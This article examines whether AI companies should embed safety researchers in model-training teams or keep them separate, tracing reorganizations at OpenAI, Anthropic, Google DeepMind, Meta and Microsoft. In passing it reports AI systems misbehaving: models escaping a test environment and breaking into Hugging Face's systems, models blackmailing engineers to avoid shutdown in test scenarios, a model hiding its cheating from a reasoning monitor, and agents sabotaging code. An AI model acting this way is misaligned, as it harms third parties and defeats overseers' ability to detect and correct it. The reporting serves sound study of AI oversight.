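# Embedding AI Safety Researchers in Capabilities Teams or Keeping Them in a Separate Organization

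## Where safety staff can sit in an AI company

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to keep those models from causing harm. A company can put these people in its capabilities teams, whose main goal is to make models more capable or to ship them. It can also put them in a separate unit, or split them between the two. The choice affects what safety staff get to see, how much pressure they feel to release on time, and whether anyone is well placed to object when the company wants to train a larger model or launch a finished one.

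AI developers have not settled on where safety staff should sit. In 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under an executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company also spread that team's work across existing teams, though OpenAI denies having disbanded it.

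### The kinds of safety work

A company makes a large language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, further training teaches it to follow instructions, write code or carry out long tasks as an agent. Product teams then build it into products for sale. Safety work happens at several points in this process, and the people who do it may have very different jobs.

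Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Many design training methods. Others do interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. They need access to the model's internals, copies saved during training (checkpoints) and a good deal of computing power.

Dangerous-capability evaluators measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. They try as hard as they can to draw out these capabilities, because a low score after a half-hearted attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks them.

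Safeguards staff take a model's capabilities as given and try to prevent people from misusing them. They train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Models that act through software tools have brought new problems, such as goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent to serve the attacker's goals. The 2026 essay *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* points out that such failures occur only once someone has deployed a model in an application with real permissions. Safeguards staff therefore have to know the product as well as the model.

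Pre-release review is mostly reading the evidence everyone else has produced and judging whether it is good enough to support a launch.

Safety work can involve changing the model or judging it. New alignment methods and refusal training change the model. A filter leaves the network alone but changes what the public can get out of it, so for most purposes it counts as a change too. Evaluators and release reviewers judge the model. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, following a survey by Ji and colleagues, distinguishes getting a system to learn the right objective from assuring that it did. An interpretability researcher might do both kinds of work in the same week.

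Whether safety staff change models or judge them matters for where they sit, because the two kinds of work have different needs. Changing a model requires the training code and the goodwill of the people who run it. Staff who judge a model need access to it and the freedom to report a bad result, and a release reviewer needs hardly any computing power. OpenAI divided its teams along roughly these lines in 2023. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) reported that one team worked on safe deployment, one on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and one on assessing models.

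### Embedded, separate and mixed structures

In an embedded structure, safety staff work inside capabilities teams and answer to those teams' managers. An alignment researcher on the post-training team, for example, shares its code, meetings and deadlines, and the head of post-training decides whether the researcher is promoted.

A separate safety organization is a unit of safety staff outside the capabilities teams, with its own managers, goals and budget. Its members may talk every day to the people who train models, but they do not work for them.

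In a mixed structure, some safety staff sit inside the capabilities teams, while others review or approve the work and have a separate reporting line, meaning that a different chain of managers sets their goals, pay and promotion. Banks have used a similar structure for years. In 2011 American regulators told banks to manage the risk that their quantitative models were wrong or misused. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* describes the result as three lines of defense: the people who build and own a model, an independent group that validates it, and internal audit. Because the builders are themselves a line of defense, they cannot leave the risk to the validators. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", which means that informed and objective people question the model critically. A small bank can scale its controls down but cannot drop them entirely.

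### Four questions inside one

Deciding whether to embed safety staff in capabilities teams or keep them separate involves at least four questions, and a company can answer each one without settling the others.

What people hear at work depends largely on who they work beside. A researcher who sits with the post-training team may learn of an odd result over lunch, days before anyone writes it up.

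The manager of the team a safety researcher sits with often sets that researcher's pay and promotion, but doesn't have to. A company can lend a researcher to a training team for a year and leave the appraisal with a safety manager. Independence is a matter of degree, because all the reporting lines in a company eventually meet. If they meet one level up, a single director weighs the safety staff's objection against the training team's deadline. If they meet only at the chief executive or the board, safety staff can take an objection higher before it reaches someone who has a launch target and the power to dismiss it.

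A safety unit may have its own managers and salary budget but still have to ask a capabilities executive for computing power. It could then hire an excellent interpretability group that has to wait for processors.

Finally, a separate safety organization does not necessarily hold the decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release. It can be large and well paid but purely advisory. A company could also give the decision right to someone embedded, such as an engineer on the pretraining team who must sign off before the next stage of a run begins.

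If each of the four questions has only two answers, the capabilities side or the safety side, there are 16 possible arrangements for any one member of staff. The definitions above specify only whom people work beside and who appraises them, so the embedded structure and the separate organization each have four versions, depending on the answers about computing power and the decision right. In the remaining eight arrangements, people sit with one side and answer to the other, as the researcher on loan does. A mixed structure has staff in different arrangements within one company.

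This makes many arguments about the subject hard to interpret. Suppose a separate safety team warns against a launch and the company launches anyway. The team may have lost because it had no decision right, and an embedded researcher without one could have lost too, perhaps with fewer people noticing. The launch alone therefore doesn't show that separate teams get ignored or that safety staff belong with the engineers.

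### What people take their job to be

Two evaluators with the same manager and budget can still do quite different jobs, depending on what each thinks the job is. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977; final version 1979) describes how people learn a new role and distinguishes two orientations they can take. A newcomer with a custodial orientation accepts the job's aims and methods as inherited, while one with an innovative orientation tries to change them. Content innovation changes the job's methods, and role innovation goes deeper and changes its purpose.

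An evaluator who inherits a set of test questions about virology could respond in three ways. A custodial evaluator runs the questions on each new model and reports the score in the usual format. A content innovator notices that written questions reveal little about a model that can operate laboratory software, and replaces them with long practical tasks, but still reports a score. A role innovator decides that reporting scores is the wrong job, and that evaluators should tell the company whether to train the next, larger model.

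The terms "innovative" and "custodial" are neutral here. A reviewer who inherits a strict checklist and sticks to it is custodial, and may be the person the company needs in the week before a launch. Much depends on who trained the reviewer. Van Maanen and Schein expected people who learn informally, by doing the work, to adopt their trainer's orientation. Epstein (1983) tested their wider theory in *Socialization practices and their consequences* by interviewing 13 supervisors in the main engineering group of a computer firm. The interviews supported six of the seven links she examined between how a firm brings people in and how they turn out.

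That is weak support, because Epstein relied on what supervisors told her about their own practices, and the firm sought individualistic, creative recruits, so hiring could explain as much as training did. Her scale also runs from non-innovative to innovative without separating new methods from new purposes. That distinction matters for AI companies because capabilities teams are full of people who invent methods. A safety researcher who learns the job among them might well pick up that habit and never think to question what the team is for.

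Van Maanen and Schein also described a trade-off that unfolds over time. Colleagues will not take a serious suggestion from a newcomer they do not yet trust, but while earning that trust, the newcomer loses the "marginality and detachment necessary to suggest critical alterations" (quoted in Revsbæk's 2014 thesis on newcomers at a large Danish industrial company). Revsbæk's own interviews do not fully fit this account. In two of the six cases she followed, the newcomer and the hiring manager had already worked together elsewhere, and the departments were already changing before the newcomers arrived. A fast-growing AI company is probably more like that than like the stable organization with long-serving staff assumed in the theory.

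### Nine days before a release

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to launch a model on the 20th of the month. On the 11th, an evaluator tries a new way of prompting it and gets working instructions for one step in producing a dangerous pathogen, a step that every earlier model got wrong. The existing tests had not revealed this. The new prompt works in 3 of 20 attempts, which could be due to chance, a scoring error or a larger problem.

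Proper tests would take four days, on processors the post-training team is using for its final adjustments. If the result holds up, the safeguards staff will need about seven more days to build and check a filter. Even if the tests start at once, those eleven days will delay the launch by two days, unless somebody begins on the filter before the results are in. Each day people spend working out who can give the order will add another day of delay.

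| | Embedded structure | Separate safety organization | Mixed structure, with the evaluator embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The head of post-training | The head of evaluations, a safety manager | The head of post-training, and the reviewers too if company rules say so |
| Who can order more tests | The head of post-training | The head of evaluations, as far as the unit's own computing power goes | The head of post-training, or the reviewers if they have computing power |
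| Who writes the evaluator's appraisal | The head of post-training | The head of evaluations | The head of post-training (a safety manager appraises the reviewers) |
| Who can delay the launch | The executive in charge of the launch | The head of the safety organization, if the unit holds the decision right; otherwise the launch executive | The reviewers, if the launch needs their approval; otherwise the launch executive |

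When it works well, the embedded structure is the fastest. The head of post-training hears by the afternoon, knows the model well enough to see what 3 in 20 might mean, and can free the processors with one message. But the same manager has a launch date to meet and will later write the evaluator's appraisal. That manager therefore decides both whether the finding is worth four days and whether the evaluator showed good judgment in raising it. If the manager attributes the result to a scoring fault, no one else is responsible for following up.

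In a separate organization, the evaluator's promotion does not depend on the launch, but access is more likely to be a problem. The evaluator may have been testing a checkpoint from the week before, and the head of post-training can truthfully reply that the team has changed the model since. If the safety unit has no processors of its own, its head must ask the capabilities side for some just before the launch, which is a bad time to ask. If the unit also has no authority over the launch decision, it can only report its finding in a memo to the launch executive. A unit with its own processors and a veto would look the same on an organization chart, but it could start testing as soon as it had the current checkpoint and hold the launch without asking anyone.

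In the mixed structure, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the reviewers learn of the evaluator's result. If company rules require the evaluator to send such a result to both sides, the reviewers have it on the 11th and can press for tests even if the head of post-training is unconvinced. If they see only a final report signed by the head of post-training, the result may reach them on the 18th, two days before the launch, although the tests they would want take four days.

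## How AI developers have placed their safety staff since 2023

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff every year since 2023, and journalists have followed those changes more closely than any other developer's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reorganized less visibly, and most of what outsiders know about their structures comes from the companies' own policies and model reports. In 2023, Meta broke up its well-known Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into generative AI product work, while Microsoft cut its well-known ethics and society team, which worked with product groups, and kept its central Office of Responsible AI.

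### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team with four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team, which worked on future systems rather than the next launch. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

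Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike complained that the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and, according to Fortune (2024), moved the remaining members into its wider research effort. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped lead post-training, took over as scientific lead for alignment, so for a few months alignment work was close to the people who trained the models. He left for Anthropic that August.

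Within ten days of closing Superalignment, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. Fortune reported that the committee would first spend 90 days reviewing the company's processes and safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was initially a member. He left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. This gives the committee real decision-making power, and no executive evaluates its members' performance. But the members are part-time directors who depend on staff for information about the models.

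OpenAI formed Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, in October 2023. *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023) lists nuclear threats among the team's subjects. OpenAI was then also looking for a new head of trust and safety, because Dave Willner had left that job in July. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* reported that by December the company had given up the search and replaced the trust and safety division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Of the three, only Safety Systems has survived without interruption or dispute. It builds guardrails and evaluates models, work that OpenAI needs for every launch.

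OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up and ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to another job in its research organization (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on a team applying AI to health care. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and by TNW's count he ran the team for about five months.

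In early 2025, while the post was changing hands, OpenAI moved part of the job to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee under Sandhini Agarwal, where it consolidated safety governance. A spokesperson said that the group decided which safeguards a model's test results required, but under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling catastrophic risks, the group could only recommend them. The company's leadership could accept or reject the advice, and the board committee oversaw the process. An evaluator in Preparedness was therefore at least two steps away from anyone who could hold back a launch.

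AGI Readiness, an advisory team at OpenAI, studied how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, took on some of the team's work, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

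### Mission Alignment

The closure that caused the most confusion was OpenAI's disbanding of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other work. Joshua Achiam, whom Altman had announced as the team's leader in September 2024, became "chief futurist".

OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Many outlets took it for the company's alignment research team. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) wrote that OpenAI described the team's focus as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistently aligned with human values. TNW called the team Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo said it seemed to be.

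Later evidence supports OpenAI on this point. Three months after the closure, Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. The groups he listed, summarized in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, include an alignment team that helps train models. In July the company still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese. Mission Alignment therefore probably doesn't belong on a list of safety research teams that OpenAI has closed. Its closure still matters to this history because Achiam, who had spent years on safety research, left the company five months later.

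Kolter's list is also the best public account of how OpenAI divided its safety work just before the summer. Besides the alignment team, he named Safety Systems, Preparedness, a model policy team that develops the document on how models should behave, and several investigations teams. In all, about 200 people worked on safety. When asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, he said other teams were now doing some of that research.

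### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

Altman oversaw OpenAI's safety teams himself until the spring of 2026. He then told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centers, The Information reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, reportedly took over safety. OpenAI did not publicly announce the change at the time, but by July Chen was telling staff whom the safety teams would answer to.

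He did so in a memo that Maxwell Zeff of Wired saw. Zeff (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

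In the memo, Chen explained that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to Wired, he put more weight on influence, saying he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

In the same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run the group since 2024, when Lilian Weng left it to help found another AI company. TNW reported that his work had covered alignment, methods of rewarding models for following written rules, and the Preparedness evaluations. Zeff writes that his departure came after the reorganization but does not say that the reorganization caused it. Gizmodo found no direct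 evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

He was one of several to leave. Achiam had announced his exit a few days earlier, and Agarwal also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Much of OpenAI's commercial leadership changed over the same weeks, so the safety departures were part of a wider turnover. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization.

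At the start of 2026, a dispute between OpenAI's safety and research teams would have gone up to Altman, the first manager they shared. After the spring change it would have gone to Chen. Since July it may go no higher than Glaese, but that depends on which capabilities teams she manages, and OpenAI has not published that. The structure is closer to a safety unit inside the research division than to full embedding, because the safety staff have kept their own teams and managers. The unit is run by someone who came from alignment and reports to the executive in charge of research.

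### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. The newspaper also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

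On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. TNW admitted that it should have sought comment before publishing its original article. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and TNW's original article both relied on that report, so the three articles are not independent evidence that OpenAI disbanded the team.

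Both sides agree that the work continues and that each subject now has its own lead, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. In May, Kolter listed Preparedness as a separate group. TNW reported that Scandinaro, the group's last head, has stayed at OpenAI but now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. The subject leads report to Jain, who is in charge of safety as a whole. OpenAI has not named anyone whose only job is to run a Preparedness team, if one still exists.

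It is also unclear whether the change embedded the work in capabilities teams. TNW's original article placed the new owners inside the teams that ship the product, while OpenAI said in its statement that they report to a safety manager. Both could be true, but OpenAI has not published where the leads sit or whether they have their own computing power. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted by Calcalist, but integration could mean a change in where people sit, whom they report to, or both.

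The company slowed work on its next model in early August, days after the reported breakup. It has not said who made that decision, so the slowdown cannot show whether the new arrangement works better or worse than the old one.

### Anthropic

Anthropic does not publish an organization chart, but its policies and model reports describe much of how it divides the work. Alignment researchers develop training methods and examine new models for deception, sabotage and hidden goals. The company publishes those findings in a system card, a long report released with the model. Fine-tuning teams carry out the post-training of Claude, the company's main model. A Safeguards team writes the rules on permitted use and looks for violations. In a 2025 account of its methods, Anthropic said that Safeguards staff also work with the fine-tuning teams on how Claude should respond to dangerous requests.

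Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead a new alignment team. TechCrunch wrote at the time that he would report to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Alignment research at Anthropic therefore had its own leadership but was part of the research side of the company, roughly where OpenAI's safety teams ended up two years later.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which evaluates dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, belonged to the policy side of the company under Jack Clark, another co-founder. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with the societal impacts and economic research teams in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, also under Clark. These evaluators do not report to the people who train the models. They are not the only source of evaluations, though, and Anthropic has not published how it divides evaluation work between the Institute and the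 research teams for each release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for handling more dangerous capabilities. The version in force from May 2025 gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving training and deployment decisions. Staff reported on what a model could do, but the formal power to approve it lay with the chief executive and the officer, who decided whether it needed stronger protections and whether the company could release it. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with a trust that elects some of the company's directors. The policy also provided for internal critics to comment on the evidence, and Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team that looks for flaws in the company's own safety case.

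Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. At the time, he was also the chief science officer, the alignment lead's manager and one of two people who had to approve a release. An alignment researcher's objection could therefore reach someone with formal power in very few steps, but that person also had a large stake in the research program. Anthropic has since revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, most heavily in February 2026.

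### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind formed an AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024 under Anca Dragan, a roboticist from the University of California, Berkeley. Dragan and two other leaders of the organization, Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar, described it in a public summary that August. Its Gemini Safety team handled safety training for the current Gemini models, while its AGI Safety and Alignment team worked on longer-term problems. Part of the AGI team did alignment research such as interpretability, and another part, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the AGI team's executive sponsor.

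So the staff who trained Gemini to be safe and the staff who tested it for extreme risks had the same senior manager, Dragan, who ran a safety organization. It is unclear from the summary whom she reported to, or how the Gemini Safety team divided its time between her organization and the much larger effort to build Gemini.

Google also has a second set of testers. Its technical reports on Gemini distinguish development evaluations, which the model's builders use to improve it, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model development team runs at important milestones. This group keeps its test questions from the builders and gives them only general findings. Otherwise the builders could train the model to do well on those particular questions, and the score would no longer mean much. Much of the advantage of a separate group comes from keeping the questions secret, regardless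 of who the group reports to.

The assurance results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. Legg ran another council for risks from AGI. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed both councils among the bodies that could approve a response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. This is a mixed structure, as defined earlier, and is probably the closest of these companies' arrangements to the independent validation that regulators ask of banks. Google has not published how often a council has turned down a model or who appraises the staff who run the assurance tests.

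### Meta and Microsoft

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019. It moved most of the members to the group that built generative AI products and others to the AI infrastructure group. A spokesperson said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act, so the breakup did not remove a strong independent check.

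Meta later appointed Summer Yue as a director of alignment inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division it created in 2025 to train its most advanced models. This keeps the work on the capabilities side, where the breakup had put it. Meta has also adopted a policy on catastrophic risks, but it has not fully disclosed which staff run the tests or who manages them.

The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off what remained of its ethics and society team but kept its central Office of Responsible AI. The team had worked with product designers and engineers, and its job was to apply the company's principles to particular products. The central office wrote those principles and the rules.

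The Microsoft team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them into other groups and left about seven. An executive, John Montgomery, told them then that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Former members told Schiffer and Newton that product staff often did not know how to apply the central office's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them. After the layoffs, Microsoft still had people to write the principles but had lost specialists in applying them.

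Microsoft kept hiring for responsible AI work, and by its own count the number of people doing it grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, though many also had other duties. The Office of Responsible AI remained on the legal and policy side of the company, under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, while other responsible AI staff worked in engineering. Microsoft therefore had a mixed structure again, but without the team that had once connected the two sides.

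The table gives the latest arrangement for which the companies' documents or press reports supply a date.

| Developer | Structure | Reporting line | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety teams with their own managers, inside a combined research and safety group | Subject leads to Jain, Jain to Glaese, Glaese to Chen; a board committee can delay releases. Not public: which capabilities teams also report to Glaese | July–August 2026 |
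| Anthropic | Alignment research on the research side; Frontier Red Team in the Anthropic Institute | Alignment lead to Kaplan (2024); Frontier Red Team within Clark's unit (2026). Not public: the line for Safeguards | May 2024–March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety organization that both trains and tests models, plus assurance testers outside the development team | Safety teams to Dragan (2024); assurance results to a council chaired by Ibrahim and King (2025). Not public: whom Dragan reports to, and who appraises the assurance testers | August 2024–2025 |
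| Meta | Alignment staff inside the division that trains models | Not public above the director of alignment | Early 2026 |
| Microsoft | Central Office of Responsible AI, with other responsible AI staff in engineering | Central office to the legal and policy side, under Smith. Not public: most lines within engineering | 2024 |

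## The case for embedding safety researchers in the teams that train models

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has made the most prominent recent case for keeping safety work close to model development. While defending OpenAI's restructuring in August 2026, he said the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards, Calcalist reported. That September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", sets standards for each, and wants them to progress together. He said the first three were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

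On that view, safety staff are much like the engineers who keep a training run from crashing. The company can't ship without them, so it has little reason to keep them at a distance. Brockman has held something like this position for years. After Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, Altman and Brockman wrote in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* (2024) that nobody could imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Dean Ball, a policy writer outside the company, defended the closure of Superalignment that year on similar grounds. He said in a reply to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he wanted safety "deeply integrated across every function of AI development".

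These advocates argued for closeness, which can mean sitting together, sharing code or reporting to the same manager. None of them argued that the head of post-training should set safety researchers' pay. Most of the benefits they describe depend on sitting together and sharing code.

### Finding problems during training

A large training run takes weeks or months, and a lot can go wrong before there is a finished model to test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4, released in 2025, was the first model family Anthropic put through a live alignment assessment during training. One problem that surfaced was agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something harmful in pursuit of a goal. In fictional test scenarios, some models blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down.

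Finding a problem early gives a company more time to act, but doesn't ensure that it will. Anthropic released Claude 4 with a tendency toward blackmail, which it described in the system card.

The argument for watching a model throughout training gets stronger as final tests get harder to design. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face 'is indicative of* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman suggested to journalists in July 2026 that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do. If nobody can test for everything, it helps to know where to look. A researcher who saw the model's coding scores jump overnight, right after a change to the training tasks, would check whether it had learned to cheat, while an evaluator who received the model a month later would see only a high score.

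Three former OpenAI safety staff have described their work in similar terms. "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else," Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies in October 2026, the week after OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak had helped investigate why OpenAI's newest models had become less monitorable, meaning that an overseer could learn less from the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Such an investigation is very hard without records of how the company trained each model. The letter doesn't argue for embedding, however. The three wanted safety staff to be free to raise concerns and consult outside experts, and they feared that their dismissal would frighten former colleagues out of doing either.

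A central team can also become a place where warnings get filed and nobody acts on them, according to TNW, because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Putting biology and cyber specialists beside the engineers would help, but the same article noted that no single team would then have a complete view of the risks. A biology specialist and a cyber specialist might each see a modest rise in risk without knowing that the other had seen one too.

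### Changing how a model learns

When safety researchers on the training team find a fault, they can change the model's training data, the rewards that reinforce some behaviors over others, or the code that applies those rewards, instead of describing the fault and asking for a fix as an outsider would.

*Teaching Claude Why* is a good example of alignment research that consists of training models. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of reducing agentic misalignment in older Claude models. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the models' scores but not their behavior in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike acting as an agent under threat of shutdown. Training on documents about Claude's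 constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

The researchers had to train versions of the model on different data and compare them to learn this, which they could not have done by studying one finished model. Their result is also a warning to embedded staff. If a bad test score is holding up a launch, the quickest way to raise the score is to train on cases like the test, and in this study that was the method whose gains did not carry over to the audits.

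The study appeared on the blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers, and its authors include Leike, so at least some of the researchers belonged to a group with its own leadership. They could do the work without reporting to a capabilities manager, as long as they were able to train models.

An experiment at OpenAI shows how much can depend on the details of a reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its written reasoning and caught much of the cheating, because the first model often wrote down what it was about to do. The researchers then lowered the reward when the second model flagged cheating. With enough of this training, the first model stopped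 mentioning its plans to cheat but went on cheating.

The error was in the training process, so correcting it meant changing that process. An outside tester can comment on such a model for months but can't repair it. The tester could still notice the growing gap between the model's actions and its written reasoning without seeing any training code, but would probably struggle to explain it.

### Testing methods on the real system

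A safety method that works on a small research model may not work on the next flagship model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes lessons from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and calls for tests in the real world as well as in the laboratory. Researchers with access only to last year's model are therefore always working from somewhat outdated evidence.

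A model may also behave differently in a safety evaluation than it does for customers, particularly if it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of this gap in AI agents and of how their interpretation of a test affects their behavior. Researchers need data from real use to measure the gap, and product teams usually control that data.

Some safety researchers have moved toward practical work of their own accord. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they were moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, they would choose problems that mattered for safety and check their progress on measurable tasks. Their argument is about how to choose research problems, and a separate team can follow it if it has good models to work with.

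Researchers who are only loosely attached to a company can invent training methods too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which a model learns from synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave. Two models that then go through identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment. Li and Wichers did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers for a limited period. To add a new stage to the production run, fellows need the cooperation of the people in charge of that run.

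Even good training methods have left plenty of failures for others to find. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more kinds of failure in advanced models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Three of the five authors gave affiliations outside Anthropic, one of them at the UK AI Security Institute. This sort of evaluation doesn't require a place on the training team.

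### Influence without a veto

Advocates of embedding also expect colleagues to listen to people who work alongside them. Brockman made a similar point about chips to Stratechery. OpenAI had spent years telling hardware makers what it wanted, and they sometimes ignored the advice. Designing its own chip gave the company expertise that it couldn't have gained by "throwing advice over the fence". Colleagues probably do listen more to a safety researcher who has fixed a broken training run than to one who sends a memo.

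The best evidence on this comes from banking. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two British banks over five years to explain why some affected important decisions while others remained technical experts whom few people consulted. Personal connections helped, but a risk manager who relied on them alone had influence mainly when somebody thought to ask. "Toolmaking" made a large difference. Some risk managers built reports and models that incorporated what business managers knew, then kept adjusting them as those managers used them. Their expertise could then shape discussions they didn't attend.

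The equivalent at an AI company might be a monitor that flags cheating during training. Engineers would want it because cheating also spoils their results, and the safety researcher who maintains it would hear about every odd case. Much of this supports Brockman's view. But the risk managers in the study belonged to risk functions with their own chiefs, so they gained influence without joining the teams that made the loans. Hall, Mikes and Millo also studied the risk managers' influence and did not show that it made their banks safer.

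Economists have a theory of why informed people can have influence without formal power. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate have several possible projects, some of them disastrous. The superior learns what the projects would yield with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own favorite. An uninformed one doesn't dare to pick blindly, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided that their interests overlap enough to make the proposal better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

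(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a separate safety office can veto new training methods but understands only one in five well enough to judge, while the training team understands nine in ten. The team then effectively decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, despite the veto. This is a strong reason to doubt that a veto is enough for a separate organization. It also suggests that safety researchers should learn enough to judge the methods themselves, which is easier if they work on the training run. Mark Chen cited OpenAI's faster schedule when he explained the July 2026 merger. That schedule strengthens the case for embedding because executives who oversee more models have less time to understand each one.

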